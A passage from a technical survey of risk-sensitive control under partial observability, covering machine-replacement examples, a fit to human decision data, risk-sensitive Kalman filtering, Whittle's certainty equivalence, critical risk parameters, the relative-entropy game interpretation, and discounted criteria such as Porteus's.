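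| Steps left | γ near 0 | γ = 1 | γ = 3 | γ to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.90 | 2.84 | 2.64 | 2 |
| 4 | 3.71 | 3.42 | 2.75 | 2 |
| 5 | 4.44 | 3.71 | 2.75 | 2 |

With five steps left, a risk-neutral controller would pay 4 to replace a failed unit, but a controller with $\gamma=1$ would not. Keeping the failed unit is the safe option because it costs exactly $Kc_f$, whereas a new unit costs $c_r$ plus an uncertain later cost, since it may fail too. The term $\ln(g_{K-1})/\gamma$ is the entropic risk of that later cost. With three steps left, the later cost is 1 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. As $\gamma$ grows, the entropic risk of this cost rises from the cost's mean of 0.1 towards its maximum of 1, and the highest price the controller will pay for a replacement falls by the same amount. With two steps left, the new unit is certain to work in the last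 step, so this price does not depend on $\gamma$.

Fernández-Gaucherand and Marcus say replacement is a risky investment because the old unit may be working and the new one may fail. Only the risk that the new unit fails explains the lower price, because the condition comes from the case in which the old unit has certainly failed, and in the model replacement costs the same whatever state the old unit is in.

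Doubt about the old unit, by contrast, favours replacement, because keeping a unit that may have failed is a gamble and replacing it works as insurance. The table below gives the normalised weight on failure above which the controller replaces the unit, again with $c_f=1$ and $p=0.1$.

| γ | Price 1.5, two steps left | Price 2.7, three steps left |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
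| 2 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.22 | Never replaces |

At the lower price, risk aversion makes the controller replace more readily, and the extra weight that the risk belief puts on costly states adds to this effect. At the higher price, the threshold first falls as $\gamma$ increases, because the insurance is worth more, and then rises, because the risk of the new unit dominates. From $\gamma\approx2.5$, the controller never replaces at this price. Risk aversion therefore lowers the highest acceptable price, but it does not always make the controller less willing to replace at a given price.

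As $\gamma$ tends to infinity, the critical price tends to $2c_f$ for every horizon of at least two steps. Fernández-Gaucherand and Marcus use Peter Whittle's word "neurotic" for a controller in this limit. They conclude that it never replaces if the price is $2c_f$ or more, and that below this price it replaces at every step but the last. The claim about lower prices is true with two steps left, provided there is any chance that the unit has failed, but false with three. Replacing at once and keeping the new unit has a worst total cost of $c_r+c_f$, and so does keeping the old unit for one step and then replacing it. The choice therefore depends on the probabilities of these worst totals, and the threshold tends to a weight of $p$ instead of zero. For example, at a price of 1.5 with $\gamma=10$ and a 5% chance that the unit has failed, waiting one step before replacing has an entropic risk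 of 2.20, compared with 2.27 for replacing immediately.

### Fitting the model to human choices

Höft and colleagues used a risk-sensitive POMDP to describe how people decide when they cannot see the state they are in. Their 55 participants played investors in a simulated stock market that was either good or bad. Selling paid 2.5 units in the good state and 1 in the bad one. A cloud of dots indicated the state by moving left for good and right for bad, and it switched direction once at a random moment. In each frame, the participant could sell, which ended the trial, or pay a small fee to wait. A trial lasted at most 180 frames, or three seconds, and the program sold automatically at the last frame. Each participant completed 480 trials, 60 in each of eight conditions that differed in which state came first, how clearly the dots moved and how much waiting cost.

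The model agent maximises the expectation of $(1-e^{-\lambda x})/\lambda$, where $x$ is its final wealth. Positive $\lambda$ means risk aversion, so $\lambda$ has the same role as $\gamma$. For an agent that thinks both states are equally likely, selling immediately is worth 1.75 if it is risk-neutral, 1.32 if $\lambda=2$ and 2.01 if $\lambda=-1$. The risk-averse agent has more to gain from watching the dots for longer. In the simulations, it tended to wait longer, while the risk-seeking agent tended to sell sooner.

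The researchers sorted the participants into five groups by response time. For each group, they chose the $\lambda$ and the sensory noise that brought the model's response-time quantiles closest to the observed ones.

| Group | People | Best λ | Distance, risk-sensitive model | Distance, risk-neutral model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.0 | 452.5 | 515.2 | 12% |
| 2 | 9 | −1.0 | 401.9 | 635.3 | 37% |
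| 3 | 12 | 0.1 | 484.7 | 495.8 | 2% |
| 4 | 7 | −0.3 | 292.0 | 304.0 | 4% |
| 5 | 15 | −0.5 | 400.8 | 450.1 | 11% |

The model with $\lambda$ helps most for group 2, whose members sold very quickly. The gain is small for groups 3 and 4, and some gain is expected from an extra parameter, since setting $\lambda=0$ gives back the risk-neutral model. Höft and colleagues report no comparison on held-out trials and no penalty for the added parameter. They also had to lower the model's waiting fee in the expensive conditions, because at the true fee the optimal agent would have sold in the first frame. They fitted the sensory noise together with $\lambda$, so the fitted values do not measure risk attitude alone. The results support the idea that people differ in how they trade evidence against waiting costs, but they are weaker evidence that exponential utility is the reason.

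The model uses the ordinary Bayesian belief and the wealth accumulated so far, which is correct for this task. The waiting fee does not depend on the hidden state, so the agent always knows what it has paid, and the only payment that does depend on the state ends the trial. The exception for known costs therefore applies, and the agent does not even need the wealth variable. The general form of the recursion adds the average reward under the belief to the agent's wealth, which would give the wrong risk in a task with hidden running costs. For the sale, the model correctly applies the utility function to each of the two possible payments before averaging.

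The experiment therefore cannot show whether people maintain anything like a risk belief. Testing this would require a waiting fee that depends on the market's hidden state and that participants learn only after the trial.

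## Linear-Gaussian systems and worst-case control

When the hidden state is continuous, such as a position or a temperature, the risk belief is a function of a continuous variable, and an agent usually cannot store it exactly. The agent can store it exactly if the state moves linearly, all the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. The risk belief is then a Gaussian curve times a number, so a mean and a covariance matrix describe its shape. Control theorists call this problem linear-exponential-quadratic-Gaussian (LEQG) control. Replacing exponential utility with expected cost gives linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, a standard engineering problem.

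### A filter that includes the cost

Let the state $x_t$ and the observations $y_t$ be vectors that follow

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=Hx_{t+1}+v_{t+1},$$

where $u_t$ is the action and the noises $w_t$ and $v_t$ are independent Gaussians with mean zero and covariances $\Sigma_w$ and $\Sigma_v$. The total cost is

$$C=\tfrac12\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\big(x_t^{\top}Qx_t+u_t^{\top}Ru_t\big)+\tfrac12\,x_N^{\top}Q_Nx_N,$$

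so the agent wants to keep the state near zero without acting too strongly.

Suppose the risk belief at step $t$ is a scaled Gaussian with mean $\hat x_t$ and covariance $P_t$. The update first multiplies it by the exponential of the current cost. Both exponents are quadratic, so adding them gives a scaled Gaussian with inverse covariance $P_t^{-1}-\gamma Q$, provided this matrix is positive definite. The remaining steps, a linear move and a linear observation, both with Gaussian noise, also preserve the Gaussian shape. If the agent starts with a Gaussian belief, its risk belief therefore stays a scaled Gaussian.

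The risk-neutral counterpart is the Kalman filter, which computes the mean and covariance of the ordinary belief. The two filters differ only in the first row of this table.

| Step | Kalman filter | Risk-sensitive filter |
|---|---|---|
| Include the current cost | $\bar x=\hat x_t,\ \ \bar P=P_t$ | $\bar x=(I-\gamma P_tQ)^{-1}\hat x_t,\ \ \bar P=(P_t^{-1}-\gamma Q)^{-1}$ |
| Predict the next state | $x^-=A\bar x+Bu_t,\ \ M=A\bar PA^{\top}+\Sigma_w$ | The same |
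| Compute the gain | $K=MH^{\top}(HMH^{\top}+\Sigma_v)^{-1}$ | The same |
| Correct with the observation | $\hat x_{t+1}=x^-+K(y_{t+1}-Hx^-),\ \ P_{t+1}=(I-KH)M$ | The same |

The term $\gamma Q$ makes the estimate depend on the cost. For $\gamma>0$, it increases the covariance and, when the state is one-dimensional, moves the mean away from zero, towards states with higher cost. As $\gamma\to0$, the term vanishes and the estimator reduces to the Kalman filter.

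Collings, James and Moore (1996), in *An Information-State Approach to Risk-Sensitive Tracking Problems*, derive such recursions for a system that must follow a moving target. Their sensor measures the state before it changes, so the observation and the cost act on the same state, and the inverse covariance becomes $P_t^{-1}+H^{\top}\Sigma_v^{-1}H-\gamma Q$. The cost enters as a sensor would but with the opposite sign, so it reduces precision instead of adding it.

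*Filtering problems with exponential criteria for general Gaussian signals* (Kleptsyna, Le Breton and Viot, 2009) shows that for a risk-seeking agent ($\gamma<0$), the covariance in the risk-sensitive filter is the error variance of an ordinary filter that also uses observations from an artificial second sensor, whose precision depends on the cost. For $\gamma>0$ the formulas still hold within limits, but they do not correspond to any such ordinary filtering problem.

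In this example, a cart's position changes at each step by the agent's action plus noise of variance 1. A sensor reads the position with an error of variance 1, and the cost of each step is half the squared position plus half the squared action. The initial belief has mean 2 and variance 1, the agent takes no action for two steps, and the sensor reads 2 both times. The table compares the filters at $\gamma=0.2$.

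| | Kalman mean | Kalman variance | Risk-sensitive mean | Risk-sensitive variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Include the first cost | 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Move | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Read 2 | 2 | 0.667 | 2.154 | 0.692 |
| Include the second cost | 2 | 0.667 | 2.5 | 0.804 |
| Move | 2 | 1.667 | 2.5 | 1.804 |
| Read 2 | 2 | 0.625 | 2.178 | 0.643 |

The agent's best estimate of the position is still 2, because the mean of the risk belief reflects past costs as well as the evidence.

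The term "risk-sensitive filter" is also used outside control, for an estimator that minimises the expected exponential of its summed squared errors. Because this cost is centred on the estimate itself instead of on a target, it increases the variance without moving the mean, so the filter gives more weight to each new reading. Some authors choose all the estimates jointly, while others choose each estimate in turn to minimise the exponential of the errors so far. The two definitions agree for squared errors, but Kleptsyna, Le Breton and Viot (2009), in *About Gaussian filtering problems with general exponential quadratic criteria*, give an example with another quadratic criterion in which they differ, because the jointly chosen estimates depend on when the problem ends.

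### Whittle's certainty equivalence

In LQG control, the engineer can design the Kalman filter and the control gain separately, a property called separation. Both depend on the dynamics, but only the filter depends on the noise and only the gain depends on the cost. The optimal controller multiplies the gain by the Kalman estimate as if the estimate were the true state, which is called certainty equivalence.

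Whittle (1981) showed that modified versions of both principles survive under exponential utility. Vitale (2013), in *Pessimistic Optimal Choice for Risk-averse Agents*, explains the method in three steps. The agent first summarises the past by a function of the present state, the past stress:

$$-\frac{1}{2\gamma}(x-\hat x_t)^{\top}P_t^{-1}(x-\hat x_t).$$

This is the logarithm of the risk belief divided by $\gamma$, without its constant. The agent then summarises the future by the future stress $\tfrac12x^{\top}\Pi_tx$, which is the optimal entropic risk from state $x$ if all states from now on were visible, again without a constant. The matrix $\Pi_t$ follows a backward recursion from $\Pi_N=Q_N$:

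$$\Pi_t=Q+A^{\top}\big(\Pi_{t+1}^{-1}+BR^{-1}B^{\top}-\gamma\Sigma_w\big)^{-1}A.$$

Finally, the agent finds the state that maximises the sum of the two stresses,

$$\breve x_t=(I-\gamma P_t\Pi_t)^{-1}\hat x_t,$$

and takes the action that would be optimal if it saw that state:

$$u_t=-R^{-1}B^{\top}\big(\Pi_{t+1}^{-1}+BR^{-1}B^{\top}-\gamma\Sigma_w\big)^{-1}A\,\breve x_t.$$

Part of the separation between estimation and control remains, because the agent can compute $P_t$ forwards and $\Pi_t$ backwards independently. But the filter now contains the cost matrix $Q$, the gain contains the noise covariance $\Sigma_w$, and the last estimate combines the two calculations.

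In the cart example, suppose three moves remain after the second reading, and there is also a penalty of half the square of the final position. The table shows what each change contributes.

| Estimate and gain | Estimate | Gain | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman estimate, risk-neutral gain | 2.00 | 0.615 | −1.23 |
| Kalman estimate, risk-sensitive gain | 2.00 | 0.719 | −1.44 |
| Mean of the risk belief, risk-sensitive gain | 2.18 | 0.719 | −1.57 |
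| Whittle's estimate, risk-sensitive gain | 2.80 | 0.719 | −2.01 |

The first row is optimal for expected cost and the last for exponential utility with $\gamma=0.2$. Most of the difference comes from the last step, in which the agent accounts for the future cost of a distant position. Replacing only the gain in an existing LQG controller would produce about a quarter of the change.

Risk aversion makes this agent act more strongly. In Vitale's economic model, a risk-averse central bank likewise changes interest rates more aggressively than a risk-neutral one, and inflation varies less. Vitale uses a recursive criterion that leaves out past costs. Under that criterion, the ordinary Kalman filter remains correct, and the cost affects the estimate only through the future stress.

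Bensoussan and van Schuppen (1983), in *Optimal control of partially observable stochastic systems with an exponential-of-integral performance index*, solved the general problem in continuous time. Their filter shows the new term on its own:

$$d\hat x=(A\hat x+Bu)\,dt+\gamma PQ\hat x\,dt+PH^{\top}\Sigma_v^{-1}(dy-H\hat x\,dt).$$

Without the middle term, this has the form of a Kalman filter. The covariance changes as well, according to

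$$\dot P=AP+PA^{\top}+\Sigma_w-P\big(H^{\top}\Sigma_v^{-1}H-\gamma Q\big)P.$$

Earlier work had covered only special cases. Speyer and colleagues allowed a cost on the final state but not on earlier states, so $Q=0$ and the Kalman filter needs no change. Kumar and van Schuppen allowed running costs but no noise in the dynamics, and their controller used the Kalman estimate plus a second quantity computed from past actions. Bensoussan and van Schuppen write that people had long believed the general case had no optimal controller with finitely many variables. Their solution needs only $\hat x$, which has the same dimension as the state, because $P$ does not depend on the observations and the engineer can compute it in advance.

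They multiply $\hat x$ by a gain that depends on both the future costs and the covariance $P$, so they conclude that separation fails. Whittle calculates the two separately, combines them only at the end, and calls the result a modified separation. The formulas agree because $\Pi_t(I-\gamma P_t\Pi_t)^{-1}\hat x_t$ equals $\Pi_t\breve x_t$. They include the factor $(I-\gamma P_t\Pi_t)^{-1}$ in the gain, while Whittle includes it in the estimate.

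### The critical γ

If $x$ is Gaussian with mean zero and variance $P$, its density falls like $e^{-x^2/2P}$, while a cost of $\tfrac12x^2$, multiplied by $\gamma$ and exponentiated, grows like $e^{\gamma x^2/2}$. Their product has a finite integral only if $\gamma P<1$. At or above the critical $\gamma$, the expected exponential cost is infinite under every policy, so the criterion can no longer rank policies.

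*Minimax LQG Control* (Petersen, 2006) lists the conditions for a finite solution. The inverse covariance must stay positive definite after the filter includes the cost, and all eigenvalues of $\Pi_t\Sigma_w$ and $\Pi_tM_t$ must be below $1/\gamma$, where $M_t$ is the covariance in the risk-sensitive filter just before the observation at step $t$. The condition on $\Pi_tM_t$ involves both the filter and the controller, so the combined problem can have no solution even when each calculation looks sound by itself.

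Here are the critical values for the cart, with an initial variance of 1 when its position is hidden.

| Number of moves | Critical γ, position visible | Critical γ, position hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.382 |
| 2 | 0.586 | 0.268 |
| 3 | 0.519 | 0.249 |
| Many | 0.500 | 0.245 |

With $\gamma=0.3$ and two moves, the agent can keep the expected exponential cost finite if it sees the cart, but not otherwise. Better sensors therefore allow the agent to be more risk-averse, in addition to reducing its cost.

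A finite POMDP with finitely many steps has no critical $\gamma$, since its total cost is bounded. James and colleagues avoid the problem in their continuous model by assuming bounded costs. The breakdown comes from combining unbounded Gaussian noise with a quadratic cost. An engineer might reasonably doubt that either assumption holds a hundred standard deviations from the target, but above the critical value, outcomes that extreme make the expected exponential cost infinite.

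### An adversary who distorts probabilities

Entropic risk has an exact interpretation as a game. Let $\mathbb P$ be the agent's model and $\tilde{\mathbb P}$ any other probability law for the same events. The relative entropy

$$D(\tilde{\mathbb P}\,\|\,\mathbb P)=\tilde{\mathbb E}\Big[\ln\frac{d\tilde{\mathbb P}}{d\mathbb P}\Big]$$

measures how far $\tilde{\mathbb P}$ departs from $\mathbb P$. It is zero if the two laws agree and infinite if $\tilde{\mathbb P}$ gives positive probability to an event that is impossible under $\mathbb P$. For $\gamma>0$,

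$$\rho_\gamma(C)=\sup_{\tilde{\mathbb P}}\Big\{\tilde{\mathbb E}[C]-\frac1\gamma D(\tilde{\mathbb P}\,\|\,\mathbb P)\Big\}.$$

An adversary chooses the probability law the agent faces to maximize expected cost minus a penalty of $1/\gamma$ per unit of relative entropy from the original model. Greater risk aversion (larger $\gamma$) lowers this penalty, so the adversary distorts the model more. As $\gamma\to0$, the penalty grows without bound and the adversary leaves the model unchanged.

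Petersen's proof needs only one candidate for the worst law: let $\mathbb P^*$ multiply each outcome's probability by $e^{\gamma C}/\mathbb E[e^{\gamma C}]$. Substituting this into the definition of relative entropy gives, for every $\tilde{\mathbb P}$ with finite relative entropy,

$$\tilde{\mathbb E}[C]-\frac1\gamma D(\tilde{\mathbb P}\,\|\,\mathbb P)=\rho_\gamma(C)-\frac1\gamma D(\tilde{\mathbb P}\,\|\,\mathbb P^*).$$

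Relative entropy is never negative, so the right side is largest when $\tilde{\mathbb P}=\mathbb P^*$.

For the lottery that costs 1000 with probability 5%, at $\gamma=0.001$, the adversary raises the probability to 12.5%, which raises the expected cost from 50 to 125.2. Subtracting the penalty of 42.7 for this distortion gives the entropic risk, 82.4.

When the state is hidden, the adversary chooses a joint probability distribution for everything the agent does not control. This covers the initial state and the noise in the dynamics and sensor in Petersen's linear model, and the initial belief, transitions and observations in a finite POMDP. The adversary may make sensor errors depend on the hidden state or on earlier noise, even if they are independent in the original model. It cannot change the agent's policy or the cost function. For linear systems with a limit on relative entropy, Yoon,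 Ugrinovskii and Petersen show in *On the worst-case disturbance of minimax optimal control* that the worst case amounts to the original system with altered parameters.

In the two-history example, if the agent plays safe after the costly first action, the worst-case law gives the bad state a probability of 0.88, the same as its normalised risk weight. If the agent gambles, that probability rises to 0.97 because the adversary can also exploit a future loss. The risk belief contains the distortion due to past costs, and the remaining costs add the rest. For the cart, $\hat x_t=2.18$ reflects only the past, while $\breve x_t=2.80$ is the mean position under the full worst-case law.

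This interpretation depends on the adversary choosing one law for the whole episode. Hansen and Sargent (2005) study such a game in *Robust estimation and control under commitment*, where the adversary commits to its distortion at time 0. By contrast, Hansen, Mayer and Sargent (2010), in *Robust hidden Markov LQG problems*, use two separate adjustments, one for errors in the transition law and another for errors in the ordinary belief that Bayes' rule produces. An agent that uses these adjustments can allow for errors in its current belief without weighting that belief by costs it has already incurred.

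In the game, moving the mean of a Gaussian noise term by $m$ standard deviations adds $m^2/2$ to the relative entropy, so the adversary incurs a penalty of $m^2/(2\gamma)$. With a quadratic cost, its gain from the shift also grows like $m^2$. The critical $\gamma$ is the point where the gain starts to grow at least as fast as the penalty, which lets the adversary make the expected cost arbitrarily large. Vitale describes an agent in this position as so pessimistic that it considers its own control useless.

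### From sums to maxima

The relative-entropy game still involves chance. Baras and James remove it by letting the noise in a finite model shrink to zero while $\gamma$ grows in inverse proportion. They start from a machine that makes no errors in its moves between states or its sensor signals. Disturbances can then interfere, with a penalty of $U(s,s';a)$ for sending the machine from $s$ to $s'$ under action $a$ and $V(s',o)$ for producing signal $o$ in state $s'$. The error-free move and signal have zero penalty.

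In their random model, a disturbance with penalty $U$ occurs with probability proportional to $e^{-U/\varepsilon}$, and likewise for $V$. The risk parameter is $\gamma=1/(\kappa\varepsilon)$ for a fixed $\kappa>0$. (Baras and James write $\gamma$ for $\kappa$, so a smaller $\gamma$ in their paper means more risk aversion.) As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, disturbances become rare, but the agent's aversion to their consequences grows at the same rate.

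Write each entry of the risk belief as $\sigma(s)=e^{p(s)/(\kappa\varepsilon)}$. The update then adds up terms of the form $e^{F/\varepsilon}$. For $n$ such terms,

$$\max_iF_i\ \le\ \varepsilon\ln\sum_{i=1}^n e^{F_i/\varepsilon}\ \le\ \max_iF_i+\varepsilon\ln n,$$

so in the limit only the largest term counts. The risk belief becomes a score for each state. If observations depend on the state after the move, the score has the update

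$$p'(s')=\max_s\big\{p(s)+c(s,a)-\kappa\,U(s,s';a)\big\}-\kappa\,V(s',o).$$

The score of a state is the highest value of any trajectory that ends there and is consistent with the observations. A trajectory's value is its total cost minus $\kappa$ times the penalties for the disturbances it requires. The initial score $-\beta(s)$ penalises unlikely starting states.

This example returns to the machine-replacement problem, with a new machine and a cost of 1 per step for a failed machine. A failure has penalty 3, a wrong signal has penalty 2, and $\kappa=1$. The operator keeps the machine for three steps.

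| Step | Signal | Score for working | Score for failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 0 | −∞ |
| 1 | Working | 0 | −5 |
| 2 | Failed | −2 | −3 |
| 3 | Failed | −4 | −2 |

After the third step, the best story for a working machine requires two false alarms. The best story for a failed machine requires only one failure, in the second step. That failure has already incurred a cost of 1, so the story's score is $1-3=-2$. In the random model with $\varepsilon=1$, the values of $\kappa\varepsilon\ln\sigma$ for the working and failed machines are −4.53 and −2.12. At $\varepsilon=0.25$, they agree with the limit to two decimal places.

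The Bellman equation changes in the same way, with a maximum over observations in place of the sum:

$$W_t(p)=\min_a\max_oW_{t+1}\big(p^{a,o}\big),\qquad W_N(p)=\max_sp(s),$$

where $p^{a,o}$ is the updated score. This is the equation of a deterministic game in which the agent chooses actions and an opponent chooses disturbances. Suppose replacing the machine costs 1.5 and two steps remain after the third signal. Keeping it now gives a value of 0, since a failed machine would cost another 2. Replacing it gives −0.5, so the operator replaces it.

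In linear-Gaussian systems, this correspondence holds at every noise level, not only when the noise is small. The integral of the exponential of a concave quadratic function equals the exponential of its maximum times a constant that does not depend on the action, so integrating and maximising lead to the same decision. This is why Jacobson could exactly match a risk-sensitive controller with a deterministic game.

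James and colleagues carry out the small-noise limit for nonlinear systems and ask when Whittle's shortcut remains valid in the game. Let $f_t(x)$ be the game's value from state $x$ when the agent sees every state. Their condition is

$$W_t(p)=\max_x\{p(x)+f_t(x)\}$$

for every step and score. If it holds, the agent can solve the much smaller game with visible states and act on the state that maximises the sum. They cite a counterexample by Bernhardsson, so the condition does not always hold.

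A choice between two doors shows how it can fail. A prize is behind one door, both possible locations have score 0, and opening the wrong door gives a loss of 1. If the agent could see the prize, it would lose nothing, so the right side is 0. Without seeing it, the agent can lose 1 whichever door it opens, so $W_t(p)=1$. Acting as if one particular state were true works poorly when the best action differs sharply between equally threatening states.

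### What the robustness guarantees cover

The duality gives a bound for models that are slightly wrong. If the true law $\tilde{\mathbb P}$ has relative entropy at most $d$ from the agent's model, then

$$\tilde{\mathbb E}[C]\le\rho_\gamma(C)+\frac d\gamma.$$

The bound holds for any fixed policy, and the exponential-utility controller minimizes the right side for its $\gamma$. In the lottery, suppose the true probability of losing 1000 is 10% instead of 5%. The relative entropy is about 0.021, so at $\gamma=0.001$ the bound is 103.1, compared with a true expected cost of 100.

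Petersen starts from the permitted model error and chooses $\gamma$ by minimising the bound. The permitted error can include a term that grows with the size of the state or the action. This matters over many steps because a bias of a tenth of a standard deviation in each of 1,000 noise terms adds up to a relative entropy of 5, which a small fixed limit on relative entropy would exclude.

One of Petersen's examples is an unstable system with two state variables, run for 500 steps, whose actuator strength may lie between 0.5 and 1.5 times its nominal value. The ordinary LQG controller does slightly better than the robust one at the nominal strength, but the robust controller does much better over the whole range.

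The bound can also be too conservative, because a limit on relative entropy allows many kinds of error that may be impossible in the real system. Petersen gives an example with a standard Gaussian variable, a cost equal to half its square, and a relative entropy of at most 1/2. If the only possible error is a shift of the mean by up to one standard deviation, where the largest shift has a relative entropy of 1/2, the worst expected cost is 1. The entropy bound is 1.57 because it also allows the variance to change.

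The deterministic game leads to a different promise. For a suitable $\kappa$, the controller ensures that

$$\text{total cost}\ \le\ \beta(s_0)+\kappa\times\text{total penalty of the disturbances}$$

for every initial state and every sequence of disturbances. This limits the cost itself and not just its average. Baras and James prove that a controller with this property exists exactly when the value of the game at the start is zero. They compare the result with H∞ control, which limits how much a system can amplify disturbances.

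In the machine example, the operator can achieve this by replacing the machine after every "failed" signal. A false alarm has penalty 2 and a genuine failure has penalty 3, and each leads to a replacement that costs 1.5. To hide a failure for another step, the opponent must produce a wrong signal with penalty 2, and the operator incurs a cost of 1. The total cost therefore never exceeds the total penalty, however long the episode lasts, and the bound still holds with $\kappa=0.75$. A smaller $\kappa$ gives a stronger guarantee, and no controller can meet it if the penalties on disturbances are small enough.

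Neither guarantee covers errors that the model rules out. If the model assigns zero probability to a sensor failure, any probability law in which the sensor sometimes fails has infinite relative entropy, and in the deterministic game the failure has an infinite penalty. Increasing $\gamma$ does not make the agent prepare for it. The relative-entropy bound also limits only the expected cost, so a single episode can still have a much higher cost. The small-noise theorem applies to a sequence of models in which $\gamma$ grows as the noise shrinks, so it does not imply that an agent with a fixed $\gamma$ in a noisy environment is a worst-case controller.

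## Discounted and average cost over long horizons

Every problem so far has ended after $N$ steps. If the process never ends, the total cost is usually infinite under every policy. The two usual remedies are to discount later costs or to divide the total by the number of steps. With discounting, one rule is optimal at every step for expected cost, but the best rule changes over time for exponential utility. The average-cost criterion avoids this, but the known existence proofs require the effect of the initial state to fade over time.

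### A risk parameter that shrinks

Let $\beta$, between 0 and 1, be the discount factor (the first section used this letter for the risk parameter of rewards). The total cost is $C=\sum_{n\ge0}\beta^n c(s_n,a_n)$. The part of the exponent that is still open at step $n$ is

$$\gamma\sum_{k\ge n}\beta^k c(s_k,a_k)=(\gamma\beta^n)\sum_{j\ge0}\beta^j c(s_{n+j},a_{n+j}).$$

After $n$ steps, the agent faces the original problem again, but with risk parameter $\gamma\beta^n$. Discounting shrinks the stakes, and an agent with exponential utility is less cautious when the stakes are small. A risk-neutral agent ranks its actions the same way at any scale, so its decision rule can stay fixed.

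The agent must therefore carry the current risk parameter, $g=\gamma\beta^n$, beside the normalised risk belief $\theta$. Write $z_g$ and $\theta_g^{a,o}$ for the scale factor and the updated risk belief when costs enter as $e^{gc}$. The finite-horizon recursion becomes

$$J(\theta,g)=\min_a\sum_o z_g(\theta,a,o)\,J\big(\theta_g^{a,o},\,\beta g\big),\qquad J(\theta,g)\to1\ \text{ as } g\to0.$$

Suppose the agent now chooses between the earlier safe action and gamble at every step, without seeing the state or the cost. The safe action costs 1, and the gamble costs 0 in the good state and 1.4 in the bad one. A new fair coin flip determines the state at each step. Let $\gamma=2$ and $\beta=0.9$.

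| Step | Current risk parameter | Entropic risk of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.083 | Safe |
| 1 | 1.80 | 1.058 | Safe |
| 2 | 1.62 | 1.033 | Safe |
| 3 | 1.46 | 1.008 | Safe |
| 4 | 1.31 | 0.984 | Gamble |
| 5 | 1.18 | 0.961 | Gamble |

The risk belief is $(1/2,\,1/2)$ before every choice, so only the passage of time explains the switch.

Bäuerle and Rieder prove that an optimal policy exists for this criterion. As in their finite-horizon result, they assume bounded costs and a bounded, continuous transition density. They also assume that costs are continuous and stay above some positive constant, and that the available actions form a compact set that varies upper semicontinuously with the visible state. A finite POMDP satisfies all these assumptions. Requiring positive costs is not restrictive, because adding a constant to the cost of every step multiplies the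 objective by a constant. Under these assumptions, the value function is the only solution of the recursion that lies between two explicit bounds, and value iteration converges to it from either bound. An optimal policy chooses every action by applying the same function to the visible state, the risk belief and $\gamma\beta^n$. The policy is not stationary, because $\gamma\beta^n$ changes at every step.

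The proof compares the infinite problem with a truncated one. If no step costs more than $\bar c$, the costs after step $n$ add at most $\beta^n\bar c/(1-\beta)$ to the total, so they add at most the same amount to the entropic risk. In the example, this bound falls below 0.01 after 69 steps.

### When the rule settles down

In the example, the agent gambles at every step from step 4 on. Jaquette stated in 1976 that some optimal policy becomes stationary in this way if there are finitely many visible states and actions. Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026), in *Policy Stability and Ultimate Stationarity in Discounted Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Control*, report a false inequality in the original argument and give a new proof. There are finitely many stationary policies, and the value of each is an analytic function of $\gamma$. The difference between two such functions cannot change sign infinitely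 often near zero, so one policy is best for all sufficiently small $\gamma$, a range that $\gamma\beta^n$ eventually enters and never leaves.

Bäuerle and colleagues note that the result fails for countably infinite state spaces. This matters here because even a two-state POMDP can have infinitely many reachable risk beliefs. A small change to the example shows the failure. Suppose the coin fixes the hidden state once and for all, and let $w$ be the sum of $\beta^n$ over the steps at which the agent gambles. The total cost is $10-w$ in the good state and $10+0.4w$ in the bad one. The expected exponential has a unique minimum at

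$$w=\frac{\ln 2.5}{2.8}\approx0.327.$$

The agent can reach this number exactly, since sums of distinct powers of 0.9 cover the whole interval from 0 to 10. In one optimal schedule, the agent gambles at steps 11, 41, 85, 118 and 143, and at infinitely many later steps.

An agent cannot follow such a schedule if it ever switches to a fixed rule that depends only on the normalised risk belief, however late it switches. The safe action costs the same in both states and leaves the risk belief unchanged, so a fixed rule that plays safe once will play safe forever. An agent that adopts such a rule therefore gambles either finitely often or at all but finitely many steps. In both cases $w$ is rational, but $\ln(2.5)/2.8$ is irrational, so every optimal policy for this POMDP keeps depending on the time.

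The practical loss from settling down is tiny. Gambling once, at step 11, and never again comes within 0.0001 of the optimal entropic risk. For visible states, Zhang, Sinha and colleagues, in *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, construct policies within any tolerance $\epsilon$ of the optimum that vary only during the first $N$ steps, where $N$ grows like $\ln(1/\epsilon)$. (They call $\gamma>0$ risk-seeking, although they minimise the expected exponential of cost, as here.)

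Other planners for visible states switch to a risk-neutral policy after a chosen step $n$. This also works with hidden states, provided the risk-neutral policy starts from the risk belief at step $n$, treated as a probability distribution, rather than the ordinary posterior. If the discounted cost from step $n$ onward varies over a range of at most $L$, the loss in entropic risk is at most $\gamma\beta^{2n}L^2/8$ by Hoeffding's inequality. In the example, $L$ is 14, and 41 steps of exact planning bring the loss below 0.01.

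### Porteus's fixed risk parameter

Porteus proposed a different criterion in 1975, which keeps $\gamma$ constant and restores a stationary optimal policy. For visible states and costs, its Bellman equation is

$$V(s)=\min_a\Big\{c(s,a)+\frac1\gamma\ln\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,e^{\gamma\beta V(s')}\Big\}.$$

The equation for the discounted total has the value at risk parameter $\beta\gamma$ on the right-hand side, where Porteus has the same function $V$ again. His objective is consequently no longer the entropic risk of a total. It is a nested evaluation,

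$$c_0+\rho_\gamma\big(\beta\,(c_1+\rho_\gamma(\beta\,(c_2+\cdots)))\big),$$

in which each $\rho_\gamma$ is conditional on the state at that time. The agent converts tomorrow's uncertain prospects into a sure cost, discounts that cost, and repeats the conversion one step earlier at full risk aversion.

Nesting penalises distant risks more than taking the entropic risk of the discounted total does. If the costs are independent and $\gamma$ is small, a variance of $v$ at step $n\ge1$ adds about $\gamma\beta^{2n}v/2$ to the entropic risk of the discounted total, but about $\gamma\beta^{n+1}v/2$ to Porteus's nested value. With $\beta=0.9$, a risk ten steps ahead counts 2.6 times as much in the nested value.

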